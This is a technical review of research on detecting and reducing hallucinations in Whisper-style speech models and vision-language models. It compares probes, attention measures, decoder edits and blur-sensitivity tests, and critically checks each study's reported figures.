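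Audio-language models have no separate cross-attention, but researchers can measure how the decoder divides its attention between the audio and its own text. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, trained a classifier to detect hallucinations from this ratio in every attention head. On parliamentary speeches, its F1 was 0.56 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.64 for Voxtral-3B, while average token uncertainty scored 0.50 and 0.42. On telephone calls, the Qwen2-Audio detector flagged 67% of transcripts when about 21% were hallucinated, and its F1 fell to 0.45, below the 0.58 for plain perplexity. The classifier averages attention over the whole output, so these scores are weak evidence of how well it would detect a hallucination at the first few words.

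### Editing the decoder

*Calm-Whisper* reports the effect of switching off self-attention heads in large-v3's decoder. Each decoder layer has 20 of these heads, which attend to the text separately. The researchers switched off the same-numbered heads in every layer and measured the share of city sounds in UrbanSound8K that still produced text. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 reduced that share from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech from 2.12% to 3.57%. Switching off a fourth head raised both figures, with the word error rate reaching 15.87%.

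They then retrained only those three heads on 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts. This reduced the hallucination rate to 15.51% and left the word error rate almost unchanged at 2.19%. The researchers describe these as 3 heads out of 20, but they retrained all three in each of the 32 layers, which makes 96 heads out of 640. When they retrained the whole decoder on the same data, hallucinations nearly vanished, but the word error rate reached 100%, the rate expected of a model that writes nothing.

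Repetition seems to depend on other parts of the model. Glazer and colleagues took 102 recordings that sent Whisper into repetition loops and replaced the output of single components with states from a clean recording. Replacing cross-attention in layer 23 ended 76% of the loops, and replacing just one cross-attention head in layer 18 was about as effective. Replacing self-attention had no measurable effect.

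Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala edit the decoder's state directly. From 1,200 clips of ESC-50, the collection of everyday sounds, they pair clips that made Whisper hallucinate with clips that it correctly left blank, and subtract one state from the other. They then find the r directions that account for most of these differences and remove them while Whisper runs:

h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B.

The rows of B are the directions, and α sets how much of the state's component along them to remove. If B is the single direction (1,0) and α is 1, the state (3,2) becomes (0,2). Edits in early layers had little effect. For large-v3, the researchers chose four directions in layer 28, one of the late layers where Jasiński and colleagues' probes did poorly. One study used noise and the other speech, and the best layer to edit need not be the one where probes work best.

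One version of the method edits every input. The gated version first runs Whisper normally and edits only if the no-speech probability is at least 0.05. The table gives percentages for the 800 held-out ESC-50 clips and for LibriSpeech's "clean" and "other" recordings.

| Large-v3 | Noise clips with text | Speech rejected, clean / other | Word error rate, clean / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 44.25 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 4.06 / 5.87 |
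| Always on | 1.50 | 10.50 / 11.47 | 12.95 / 13.13 |
| Gated | 8.38 | 2.86 / 1.40 | 6.17 / 6.57 |

The always-on version discards about one speech recording in ten. It works largely by raising the no-speech probability, so Whisper rejects more clips at its threshold of 0.6, including some real speech.

The gate does not change clips whose no-speech probability is below 0.05, so the drop in the hallucination rate from 44.25% to 8.38% must come from clips that scored between 0.05 and 0.6. The unedited Whisper therefore assigned a no-speech probability above 0.05, before the first word, to at least four in five of the clips on which it hallucinated, but these scores were below the standard threshold of 0.6.

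Lowering the threshold uses some of this signal without any editing. For the medium-sized Whisper, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 cut the average hallucination rate from 29.49% to 13.08% and rejected 0.80% of speech. Gated projection at 0.6 cut the hallucination rate to 5.09% but rejected 7.03% of speech. Comparing the two methods at equal rejection rates would show how much the editing adds. A separate speech detector in front of large-v3 also performed well. It rejected no LibriSpeech recordings and had an average hallucination rate of 5.24%, against 4.09% for gated projection.

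LibriSpeech may understate such losses in recognition, because it consists of long read passages. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested models on synthetic recordings of phrases that Whisper tends to hallucinate, such as "thank you for watching". Large-v3 recovered 70% of them. After fine-tuning on a mix in which 77% of clips had an empty target transcript, most versions recovered fewer than 60%, although their LibriSpeech error rates barely changed. Adding spoken versions of the phrases to the training data raised recovery in 32 of 33 paired runs, and in 31 it also reduced hallucinated words on real audio without voices. *Calm-Whisper* reports retraining on non-speech audio alone and checking recognition on LibriSpeech, so it could have missed such a loss.

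### Three rates for the same model and sounds

Three papers report different hallucination rates for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K before any intervention, and each counts hallucinations differently. *Calm-Whisper* counts any output and reports 99.97%. Aparin and colleagues count any clip that passes Whisper's two-part filter and report 95.98%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala count any text left after applying the no-speech threshold alone and report 76.08%. Some of Zolkepli's figures count only outputs that contain words.

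Four made-up noise clips show how the definitions diverge:

| No-speech probability | Average log-probability | Output | Any output | Passes two-part filter | Text left after threshold | Contains words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.3 | "so" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.7 | −1.4 | "so" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | "." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | nothing | No | Yes | No | No |

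No two definitions agree on all four clips, and the choice of definition can change real results substantially. On 42 recordings of room tone, Zolkepli found that large-v3 produced words for 61.9% and some output, counting a lone full stop, for 100%.

Both later papers nevertheless compare their results with *Calm-Whisper*'s 15.51%. Aparin and colleagues report 19.88% from steering two encoder layers, and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report 2.74% from their gated method. The second comparison favors the projection, because applying the no-speech threshold to *Calm-Whisper*'s output could only lower its 15.51%. Percentage reductions from each paper's own baseline aren't comparable either, because each definition leaves a different set of clips to fix.

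### Both parts on the same cases

Glazer and colleagues come closest to comparing the encoder and decoder directly, and they intervene on the model instead of probing it. They synthesised 700 sentences in which an unlikely word sounds like a likely one, such as "white lice" for "white rice". Whisper wrote the likely word in 153 of them. The researchers then replaced all or part of the states of individual components with states recorded on white noise. Changes to the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 cases, and changes to the decoder did so in 126. Together they restored 136, so about 120 errors could be corrected by changing either the encoder or the decoder.

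The researchers conclude that the bias towards the likely word originates in the encoder. The overlap makes that hard to establish, for the same reason that steering the encoder cannot show where a hallucination originates. They also tried many components for each sentence, so some changes could have produced the right word by chance. The result would be stronger if they had counted how often the same changes introduce errors in words that Whisper had transcribed correctly.

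No published study appears to have trained encoder and decoder probes on the same hallucination labels. Aparin and colleagues probed only the encoder, on noise, with labels from Whisper's filter, while Jasiński and colleagues probed only the decoder, on speech, with human labels. *WhiSQA* (2025) considers features from both parts of the small Whisper model, but to predict recording quality. HALAS and Whisper's weights are public, so researchers could run a direct test by saving the encoder's states and the decoder's first-step states for the same 3,611 clips and training both probes on the human labels.

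## Vision-language models before the first word of the answer

Kogilathota and colleagues trained probes on the encoder and the decoder of vision-language models with the same labels, which nobody appears to have done for speech. They gave eight models 10,000 questions about images and tried to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether its answer would be wrong.

The questions came from six benchmarks. The largest were AMBER (3,926 questions), HaloQuest (2,784 adversarial questions) and POPE (1,230 questions about whether an object is present). The other three covered general reasoning, optical illusions and mathematics with diagrams. Two-thirds of the questions were yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference answer, without seeing the image, and marked it as hallucinated if it invented something, contradicted the reference or was completely incorrect. The label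 therefore means little more than "wrong answer". GPT-4 applied it to about one answer in ten, and agreed with the consensus of three human annotators on 97% of 200 sample cases.

The probes were small neural networks, which are more flexible than linear probes. The researchers trained them on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. The table gives AUROCs for probes on the last image position at the decoder's final layer and on the last question position at five depths.

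| Model | Encoder average | Last image position | Question: first layer | Quarter depth | Half depth | Three-quarter depth | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Molmo 7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
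| Phi-4 5.6B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| FastVLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

In seven of the eight models, the last question position was clearly the best place to probe. The averages in the paper's text (0.70, 0.71 and 0.89 for the three places) are slightly higher than those in its table. In Gemma-3, the score rose at every step, from 0.72 at the first layer to 0.93 at the last. Several other models peaked at earlier layers. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that the last layers specialise in predicting the next word, which may also explain the late drop in Whisper's decoder.

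FastVLM is the exception, and its score fell with depth. The researchers attribute this to weaker integration of image and text. That explanation is hard to reconcile with how a decoder works, because the decoder computes the first word of the answer from the final state at the last position. Reading the state at the wrong position would also produce this pattern.

Gemma-3 got about 108 in every 1,000 questions wrong. At its best threshold, the probe at the last question position would flag about 134 of those 1,000 questions, including 77 that the model got wrong. The encoder probe would flag about 245, including 44 that the model got wrong. These results slightly overstate how well both probes perform, because the researchers picked the thresholds on the test questions.

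For a yes-or-no question, the decoder has also finished computing the choice between yes and no by the end of prefill. A probe on the final layer then predicts whether an answer the decoder has effectively chosen is wrong, so the prediction comes less early than "before the first word" may suggest.

### The encoder never receives the question

A lower score for the encoder was therefore to be expected. If every picture came with ten questions and a model answered exactly one per picture wrongly, an encoder probe would give all ten questions about a picture the same score. Its AUROC would be 0.50 even if the encoder registered every kind of damage perfectly.

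The last image position also comes before the question, and its average score is the same 0.69. The average rises to 0.87 where the question enters, so the rise probably comes much more from access to the question than from any difference between encoder and decoder. The benchmarks also don't pair clean images with damaged copies, so the 0.69 doesn't measure how well these encoders register damage.

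Kogilathota and colleagues propose that some models, such as Qwen2.5-VL, represent the relevant visual evidence in the encoder, while others represent it only after combining image and text. Phi-4 seems to fit the second type, with scores of 0.62 for the encoder and 0.77 at the last image position in the decoder. But the decoder had received only the encoder's output by that position, so the encoder's lower score must come from the averaging or the probe.

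### Recognising the kind of question

Error rates differed greatly between subjects, from about 6% in the easiest to 47% for questions about video sequences. A detector that recognised only the subject and ranked subjects by average error rate would reach an AUROC of about 0.64, not far below the encoder's 0.69. An encoder can easily tell a diagram or a celebrity portrait from a street scene. Qwen2.5-VL's error rate ran from 0.9% on questions about relationships to 9.1% in a mixed group that includes mathematics and identity, and this variation may be part of why its encoder probe did so well.

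The random split makes such shortcuts easy, because all six benchmarks appear in both the training and the test questions. POPE also has several questions about each picture, and the researchers describe no step to prevent the same picture from appearing in both sets. An encoder probe could therefore have memorised individual pictures that are difficult for a model.

*Overthinking Causes Hallucination* (Shoby, Huy and colleagues, 2026) shows that a detector built on encoder features can transfer badly. HalLoc, which uses CLIP's features, scored 0.80 at spotting invented objects in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. On AMBER's images it scored exactly 0.50, which suggests that it classified every object the same way.

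Results within a single subject are stronger evidence, because knowing the subject doesn't help a probe there. At the last question position, the AUROC was 0.86 in each of the two largest subjects, attribute recognition and visual understanding, which together make up 60% of the data. It was 0.69 for questions about knowledge and identity and 0.46 for video sequences, though the test set had only about 34 video sequence questions. Probes without access to the question scored 0.57 on attribute errors and 0.56 on relationship errors, averaged over the models.

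The first-layer scores are the most suspect in the table. Probes on Qwen2.5-VL, Llama-3.2 and Phi-4 reached 0.86 at that layer, where the decoder has barely begun to process the input. Probes on LLaVA and SmolVLM2 scored 0.50 there, which is expected if the last position holds a fixed part of the prompt template that has not yet taken in information from the rest of the input. The early scores in the other three models may come largely from the wording of the question. Training a probe on the questions without the images would measure how much the wording contributes.

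### How image content reaches the last position

Whether the image could have contributed so early depends on how its content moves through the decoder. Attention is the only route between positions, and researchers can cut it selectively. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, did this in four LLaVA models. Each attention layer computes

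A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M),

where Q and K hold the queries and keys, d is their width, and M is a mask. Setting an entry of M to minus infinity makes the corresponding weight zero, so one chosen position receives nothing from another. The researchers blocked a window of nine layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer, 100 × (p₂ − p₁)/p₁. A fall from 0.8 to 0.32, for example, is a change of −60%.

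In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking the path from image to question lowered the probability most in two places. In roughly the first four layers, it fell by about 60% on average, mainly from blocking parts of the picture that the question did not mention. Around layer 10, it fell again by about 21% in four of the six kinds of question, mainly from blocking the objects the question asked about. So general content from the whole picture reaches the question's words first, and the relevant details follow.

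In the middle layers, the combined information moves from the question's words to the last position. The correct answer's probability at that position then rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle of the decoder. Cutting the path from the question's words lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30%, while cutting the direct path from the image had little effect on most questions.

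These results fit the high probe scores from half depth onwards. They also make it seem more likely that the earlier scores reflect a response to the question, because LLaVA's probe had already reached 0.85 at quarter depth, before the middle layers, which transfer most of the answer-relevant information. The evidence is indirect, because Zhang and colleagues used only questions that the models answered correctly, and information about difficulty could be transferred earlier than information about the answer. They also did not test Qwen2.5-VL, Llama-3.2 or Phi-4.

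*Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) also proposes that the last input position holds visual information matched to the question, and uses that information to keep later words closer to the image.

### Attention maps and hidden states

An attention map shows which parts of a picture the decoder draws on. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no correlation between how sharply this map is focused and whether the answer is correct. As part of a set of measurements called the VLM Reliability Probe, the researchers averaged the attention from the answer's words to the image patches, then computed how widely it spread (its entropy) and how many separate clusters it formed. On 3,090 questions to LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for the spread and 0.001 for the number of clusters.

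One photograph shows a dog on a surfboard, wearing a red collar. When asked whether the dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma answered "No", even though its attention was concentrated in a single area, more tightly than for 85% of the images.

The researchers then compared several ways of predicting errors on 1,000 difficult POPE questions:

| Signal (AUROC) | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
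| Spread and clustering of attention | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the output probabilities | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Confidence in the answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Probe on hidden states, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The probe figures may be unreliable. The paper repeats the same three values for LLaVA-Bench, a set of 90 open-ended questions, almost certainly because of a copying error. Its appendix lists a linear probe on the last hidden state at only 0.620. Qwen2-VL's reported accuracy is 28.8%, which is very low for a test with many yes-or-no questions, so the scoring may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. If so, a probe that detected the format would appear to predict errors.

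The weak results for output probabilities don't generalize either. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for plain entropy on POPE with the same LLaVA model. In Mann and colleagues' own tests on two further benchmarks, one of everyday scenes and one of text in images, hidden-state probes beat output confidence in three of six comparisons. For LLaVA on everyday scenes, the probe led by 0.745 to 0.559, but for PaliGemma, confidence led by 0.892 to 0.795. Kogilathota and colleagues report no comparison with output confidence, so hidden information may contribute less to their 0.87 than it appears to.

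Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, which lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Attention therefore contributes to accuracy, even though its shape is a weak predictor of whether an answer is correct.

Interventions on hidden states had much smaller effects. In LLaVA's last layer, switching off the five neurons that best predicted errors lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%, or four answers out of 200, while switching off five random neurons made no difference. In PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, switching off either the ten most predictive neurons or a random half of the layer hardly changed accuracy. The researchers conclude that these two models spread the signal across many neurons, but the results fit equally well with the models not using the signal. Accuracy is also a poor test of whether a model uses the signal, because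 a model that did might decline to answer or express doubt, which a count of correct answers wouldn't show.

### Why averaged attention misleads

Attention is more informative than the near-zero correlations suggest. A network that Mann and colleagues trained on LLaVA's full attention maps from every layer reached an AUROC of 0.725. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) built a detector for objects that a model had invented in image descriptions. It scored 0.935 with separate attention values for each layer and head, and 0.828 without them.

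Zohrabi and colleagues also explain that averages mislead because attention to the image falls as a description gets longer, and invented objects tend to come late. Suppose that attention is 0.30 for real objects early in the text and 0.10 for late ones, while invented objects get 0.32 early and 0.12 late. If 80% of the real objects and 20% of the invented ones come early, the averages are 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for invented ones. Real objects have the higher average, although invented ones get more attention at each position. They found this reversal in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions. It is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend changes direction when groups are combined.

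A detector can exploit the pattern without using the image. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored each object only by how late it appeared in the description. This score had an average AUROC of 0.797 over six models, compared with 0.813 for the best of seven established detectors, which adds up attention to the image.

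Researchers tested how much the detectors depended on an object's position in the answer by deleting the sentences before the object and recalculating its score. They then replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which kept the object in roughly the same place. They estimated that position accounted for 93% of the fall in one attention score and 98% of the fall in a related one, but only 20% for a method that compares the word's internal state with the image patches. Position can't affect probes at the end of prefill in this way, because no word of the answer has a position yet.

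### What waiting for more words adds

Part of the uncertainty about an answer may not be settled before generation. Many systems choose words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) therefore defines the target, for text-only models, as the risk

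p*(x) = Σₐ p(a | x) · 1[a is wrong],

which adds up the probabilities of all wrong answers a to the input x. If a model errs in three samples out of ten, p* is 0.3. Even a perfect probe can't tell in advance which three samples will be wrong, but a detector that waits can look at the answer in progress.

Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025), in *Diverging Towards Hallucination*, measured what the first ten tokens add to the first. Their baseline was a linear probe on the scores that the decoder gives every word in its vocabulary for the first output token, which are available as soon as prefill ends. Their own method estimates from each token's scores the probability pₜ that the answer is reliable, and sums

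Λ = Σₜ log(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)).

The method flags an answer if the total is negative. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 give terms of 0.41, −0.41 and −1.39, which add up to −1.39, so the method flags an answer that would have passed on its first token alone. The table shows AUROCs averaged over four older models.

| What the detector has to identify | First token | First ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a false premise | 0.961 | 0.952 |
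| Unsafe requests | 0.964 | 0.962 |
| Wrong counts of overlapping circles | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Wrong counts of overlapping triangles | 0.845 | 0.913 |
| Wrong counts of line crossings | 0.888 | 0.896 |
| Wrong answers to mathematics questions | 0.714 | 0.713 |
| Wrong self-assessments on mathematics questions | 0.736 | 0.790 |

The first row tests for a mismatch between image and question, such as a photograph of two cats with the question "What are the three cats doing?" Using tokens after the first did not improve detection. The models answered only 55% of these questions correctly, so the mismatch was easy to detect from the decoder's output scores even when the answer did not reflect it. However, the normal questions came from a different source than the misleading ones, so the probe may have relied on differences in style.

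Waiting for ten tokens helped most when the models counted shapes or judged their own earlier answers. Some of that gain may come from the better classifier, since the ten-token method uses a neural network and the baseline is linear. Running the network on the first token alone would separate the effect of the classifier from that of the extra tokens.

In a long description the error may not exist until the model reaches a particular word. Shoby and colleagues look for it there by converting every decoder layer's state into a best guess at that word. After a prompt about a person washing something at a sink, the guesses included apple, sink, lemon and soap before the last layer settled on a dish that wasn't in the picture. Their score multiplies the share of distinct guesses by the average entropy over the L layers:

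S = (number of distinct guesses / L) × (1/L) Σ Hₗ.

With 32 layers, eight distinct guesses and an average entropy of 6, S is 1.5. A small network that used S with entropy and attention from every layer reached an AUROC of 0.897 on LLaVA-1.5, 0.854 on Gemma-3 and 0.869 on Qwen3-VL. Without S, it reached 0.866 on LLaVA-1.5, so most of the performance came from the other features. Chen and colleagues did not include S in their comparison, and it is unclear how much S depends on a word's position.

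Wen and colleagues' results show the same contrast between short and long answers. Their detector measures how attention shifts between neighbouring layers, then hides the most relevant part of the image and checks whether the predicted word becomes less likely. On LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, the detector scored 0.874, compared with 0.726 for plain entropy. On POPE, where the first word is usually the whole answer, it scored 0.814, compared with 0.811 for entropy, although it needs a second pass through the model with the altered image.

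## When the encoder registers a change and the answer does not

Hiding the relevant part of an image also tests whether the answer depends on it. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each image that a question asked about and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. For many questions they hardly changed, although a probe on the model's encoder could often distinguish the blurred image from the clean one.

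### Blurring what the question asks about

For a question like "Is there a spoon in the image?", Zhang's software extracted the word "spoon", used an object detector to find a matching region and blurred it. If the detector found nothing, the software blurred the whole image. The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) then compares the probabilities p(v) of candidate tokens v for the clean image with the probabilities p′(v) for the blurred one:

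VSI = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / p′(v)).

The VSI is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer probabilities before and after the input is blurred, and it is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Zhang calls a sample insensitive if its VSI is below 0.05. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 and "no" 0.10. If blurring changes these to 0.85 and 0.15, the VSI is 0.01. If it changes them to 0.60 and 0.40, the VSI is 0.23, even though the answer is still "yes".

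Zhang tested six vision-language models on POPE, MMVP (simple visual properties that CLIP tends to miss) and HallusionBench (illusions and charts). Between 40% and 97% of samples were insensitive, depending on the model and benchmark. When Zhang blurred whole images for Qwen3-VL, only 6% of samples were insensitive, so its answers depended at least partly on the images.

To test the encoder, Zhang took 200 questions from POPE and MMVP and kept the 83 on which Qwen3-VL was insensitive. Zhang then trained linear probes on each model's encoder to distinguish clean images from blurred ones, keeping both versions of each image together in either the training or the test data. High-VSI samples from the same 200 served as controls.

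| Model | Probe accuracy, 83 insensitive samples | Probe accuracy, controls | Top answer changed, 83 insensitive samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.734 | 0.893 | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.764 | 0.885 | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 0.741 | 0.889 | 8.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.722 | 0.859 | 6.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.789 | 0.906 | 10.8% |
| Idefics3 8B | 0.753 | 0.876 | 8.4% |

The answers also changed more often on the controls. Zhang subtracts the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and gets a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 for every model. Zhang concludes that on the insensitive samples "the path from encoder to output is simply silent".

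### How much of the gap is real

The subtraction exaggerates the gap. If the encoder registered nothing, the probe would still be right half the time by chance and the model would never change its answer, which would give a gap of 0.50. Rescaling the probe's accuracy a to 2a − 1, so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, reduces the gap to between 0.38 and 0.47. Even then, the two numbers measure different things, because the probe is tested on whether the image is blurred and the model on a question about something else.

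Part of the result also follows from how the samples were chosen. Zhang picked the 83 samples because Qwen3-VL's output hardly changed on them. With two possible answers, a VSI below 0.05 lets the top answer flip only if its original probability was below about 0.66, so Qwen3-VL was almost certain to change few answers, and it changed two (2.4%). The results from the other five models are better evidence because those models were not used to select the samples. They each changed between five and nine of the 83 answers, but these figures are probably still too low, since models tend to be insensitive on the same samples (the average rank correlation between two models was 0.40).

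Probe accuracy was also 0.12 to 0.16 lower on the insensitive samples than on the controls. The blur was therefore harder to detect in the encoder in the same cases where the output did not change. Smaller blurred regions could explain both results, and comparing samples with blurred regions of equal size would test this.

An answer may also stay the same because it is still correct. About half of POPE's questions ask about an object that isn't in the picture. Zhang's detector found a region for more than 97% of the questions, so it must often have marked something else, and blurring that region should not change a correct "no". Qwen3-VL was wrong only 10.5% of the time in the fifth of POPE samples with the lowest VSI, and never wrong in the highest fifth. On MMVP, it was wrong more often in the highest fifth (25%) than in the lowest (15%).

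Some of the insensitivity may come from a fault in text generation. Qwen3-VL endlessly repeated a meaningless token on 28% of POPE questions, and the smaller Qwen2.5-VL did so on 67%. Zhang excluded these cases from the accuracy figures but not from the sensitivity scores, so a sample looks insensitive if the model starts the same repetition with and without the blur.

The experiment measured the encoder and the output but nothing in between, so it does not establish the claim that the signal is not passed on. Zhang acknowledges that the experiment does not locate the failure within the language model. The decoder's states may well differ for the blurred image even though the answer stays "yes".

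All six encoders registered the blur well above chance on images where the answers seldom changed, so a steady answer is poor evidence that the image was intact. The clearest failures are 11 samples on which three models were all insensitive, confident and wrong, in some cases about objects in plain view. However, low sensitivity is a weak predictor of errors in general. Its AUROC was typically between 0.45 and 0.60 on the three benchmarks. With the largest model, it reached 0.85 on mathematics and 0.87 on science, but from only 34 and 46 questions. With LLaVA-1.5, it fell to 0.29 on mathematics.

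### What the connector changes

Before the blur can affect the decoder, its trace has to pass through the connector. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured what connectors do to image vectors in LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. Their first measure finds each image's k nearest neighbours in a collection before and after the connector and computes the share that stays the same:

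R(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k.

If two of an image's three nearest neighbours remain, R is 0.67. LLaVA and Idefics2 kept about half of the neighbours, and Qwen2.5-VL kept about a tenth.

However, the new neighbours may be better matches than the old ones. Li and colleagues used the vectors from before and after the connector to search a collection of bird photographs for the same species. After the connector, the share of searches with a correct result among the first five fell from 21.8% to 17.2% in LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% in Idefics2. In Qwen2.5-VL, whose connector had rearranged the images most, it rose from 11.7% to 26.4%.

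The second measure estimates how much detail the connector loses. The researchers trained a separate network to rebuild the encoder's patch vectors from the connector's output, and counted the squared error at each patch as loss. Idefics2's connector compresses 576 patch vectors into 64. Its captions for the quarter of COCO photographs with the most loss averaged 40.8 on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, compared with 66.1 for the quarter with the least loss. The corresponding scores for LLaVA were 74.0 and 87.0. Across individual photographs, loss was only weakly correlated with caption score in Idefics2 (rank correlation −0.21) and LLaVA (−0.08), and there was no relationship in Qwen2.5-VL.

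On questions about photographs taken by blind people, LLaVA and Idefics2 tended to be less accurate when the loss was in the patches that contained the answer. For example, when asked for the fifth number in a picture, LLaVA answered "18" instead of "8". Some of the patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the most loss.

Li and colleagues note that a rebuilding error may reflect a poor rebuilding network instead of a lossy connector. In their own check on LLaVA's connector, the average error on the blind users' photographs was 0.050 with a simple network and 0.237 with a transformer, the type they used for the other two models. Qwen2.5-VL's error on COCO was 1.07. The researchers standardised the vectors, so if the error is an average over dimensions, as its size suggests, a network that always returned the average vector would score about 1. The method may have failed on this model,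 which would explain why the losses measured for it predicted nothing.

Neither measure compared clean images with damaged copies. A blur signal could weaken in the connector, but these results do not show that it does.

### From the middle layers to the answer

Evidence for the correct answer can be readable inside the decoder and still have little effect on the model's answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changed the correct count, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 billion parameters, counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it counted the normal picture correctly, it gave the same answer for the edited picture.

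The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, at each of the decoder's 36 layers to predict a count from one to nine from the state at the last prompt position. In half of the cases where the model had given the familiar count, the probe at one or more middle layers gave the true count a probability above 50%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the share was 62.5%. The true count could pass 50% at any of several layers, so it would help to know how often a count that was neither true nor familiar also passed 50%.

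To see when the evidence starts to affect the answer, Zhou and colleagues subtracted the score for the familiar count from the score for the true one and measured how much this margin changed from the normal to the edited picture, once with the probe's scores at each layer and once with the model's output scores. The two changes were only weakly related in layers 12 to 23, with a slope of 0.12, but the slope was 0.88 in layers 24 to 35. Two other models showed the same late rise. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because the output scores are computed directly from the final state.

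An intervention gives better evidence. The researchers ran the 3-billion-parameter model on the normal picture and, at one layer, replaced the state at the last prompt position with the state from the edited picture. Replacing it after layer 26 moved the output margin towards the true count by 0.07, and replacing it after layer 27 moved the margin by 0.22. Nearly all of the increase came from layer 27's attention step. At the final layer, the shift was 0.30.

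By then the swap replaces everything the next token depends on, so 0.30 is the whole average effect of editing the picture. The edit multiplies the odds of the true count against the familiar one by only 1.35. The third leg therefore gained more influence in the late layers than in the middle ones, but still very little.

The swap also left the image positions untouched, which matters because those positions can strongly affect the answer. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used pictures with an unexpected colour, such as a blue banana. At a layer partway through the decoder, they replaced the states with those from a picture of an ordinary yellow banana. Replacing only the last position changed at most 1% of answers from the visible colour to the familiar one. Replacing every position changed 60% to 84% of answers, and the image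 positions accounted for most or all of the effect in each of the nine models tested this way.

The visible colour was thus influencing the answer through the image positions long before the last layers. Zhou and colleagues found that the evidence takes effect late at the last position, probably because layer 27 moves it there from other positions. On the way, it reaches the text positions. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL still answered between 82% and 96% of questions about natural images correctly, depending on the task, when the image was replaced with noise but the original states at the text positions were restored in every layer.

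A weak visual signal does not explain most of the wrong answers about colour. In the ten models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested, the internal states for the blue and the yellow banana differed about as much when the model answered "yellow" as when it answered "blue". Linear probes a tenth of the way through the decoder read the colour about equally well in both cases. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) likewise finds that, for deliberately altered images, successful and failed attacks diverge in the decoder.

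### Answers that survive any amount of blur

Zhou and colleagues also blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until no outlines were visible. The three models kept the same answer through every step on 29%, 32% and 48% of the questions. On RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels, about half the answers never changed, and 93.3% of these were right. Blurring reduced accuracy on all RePOPE questions from 92.7% to 56.8%. The researchers conclude that models get credit on benchmarks for answers that do not depend on the detail in the images, although they acknowledge that an unchanged answer can be justified.

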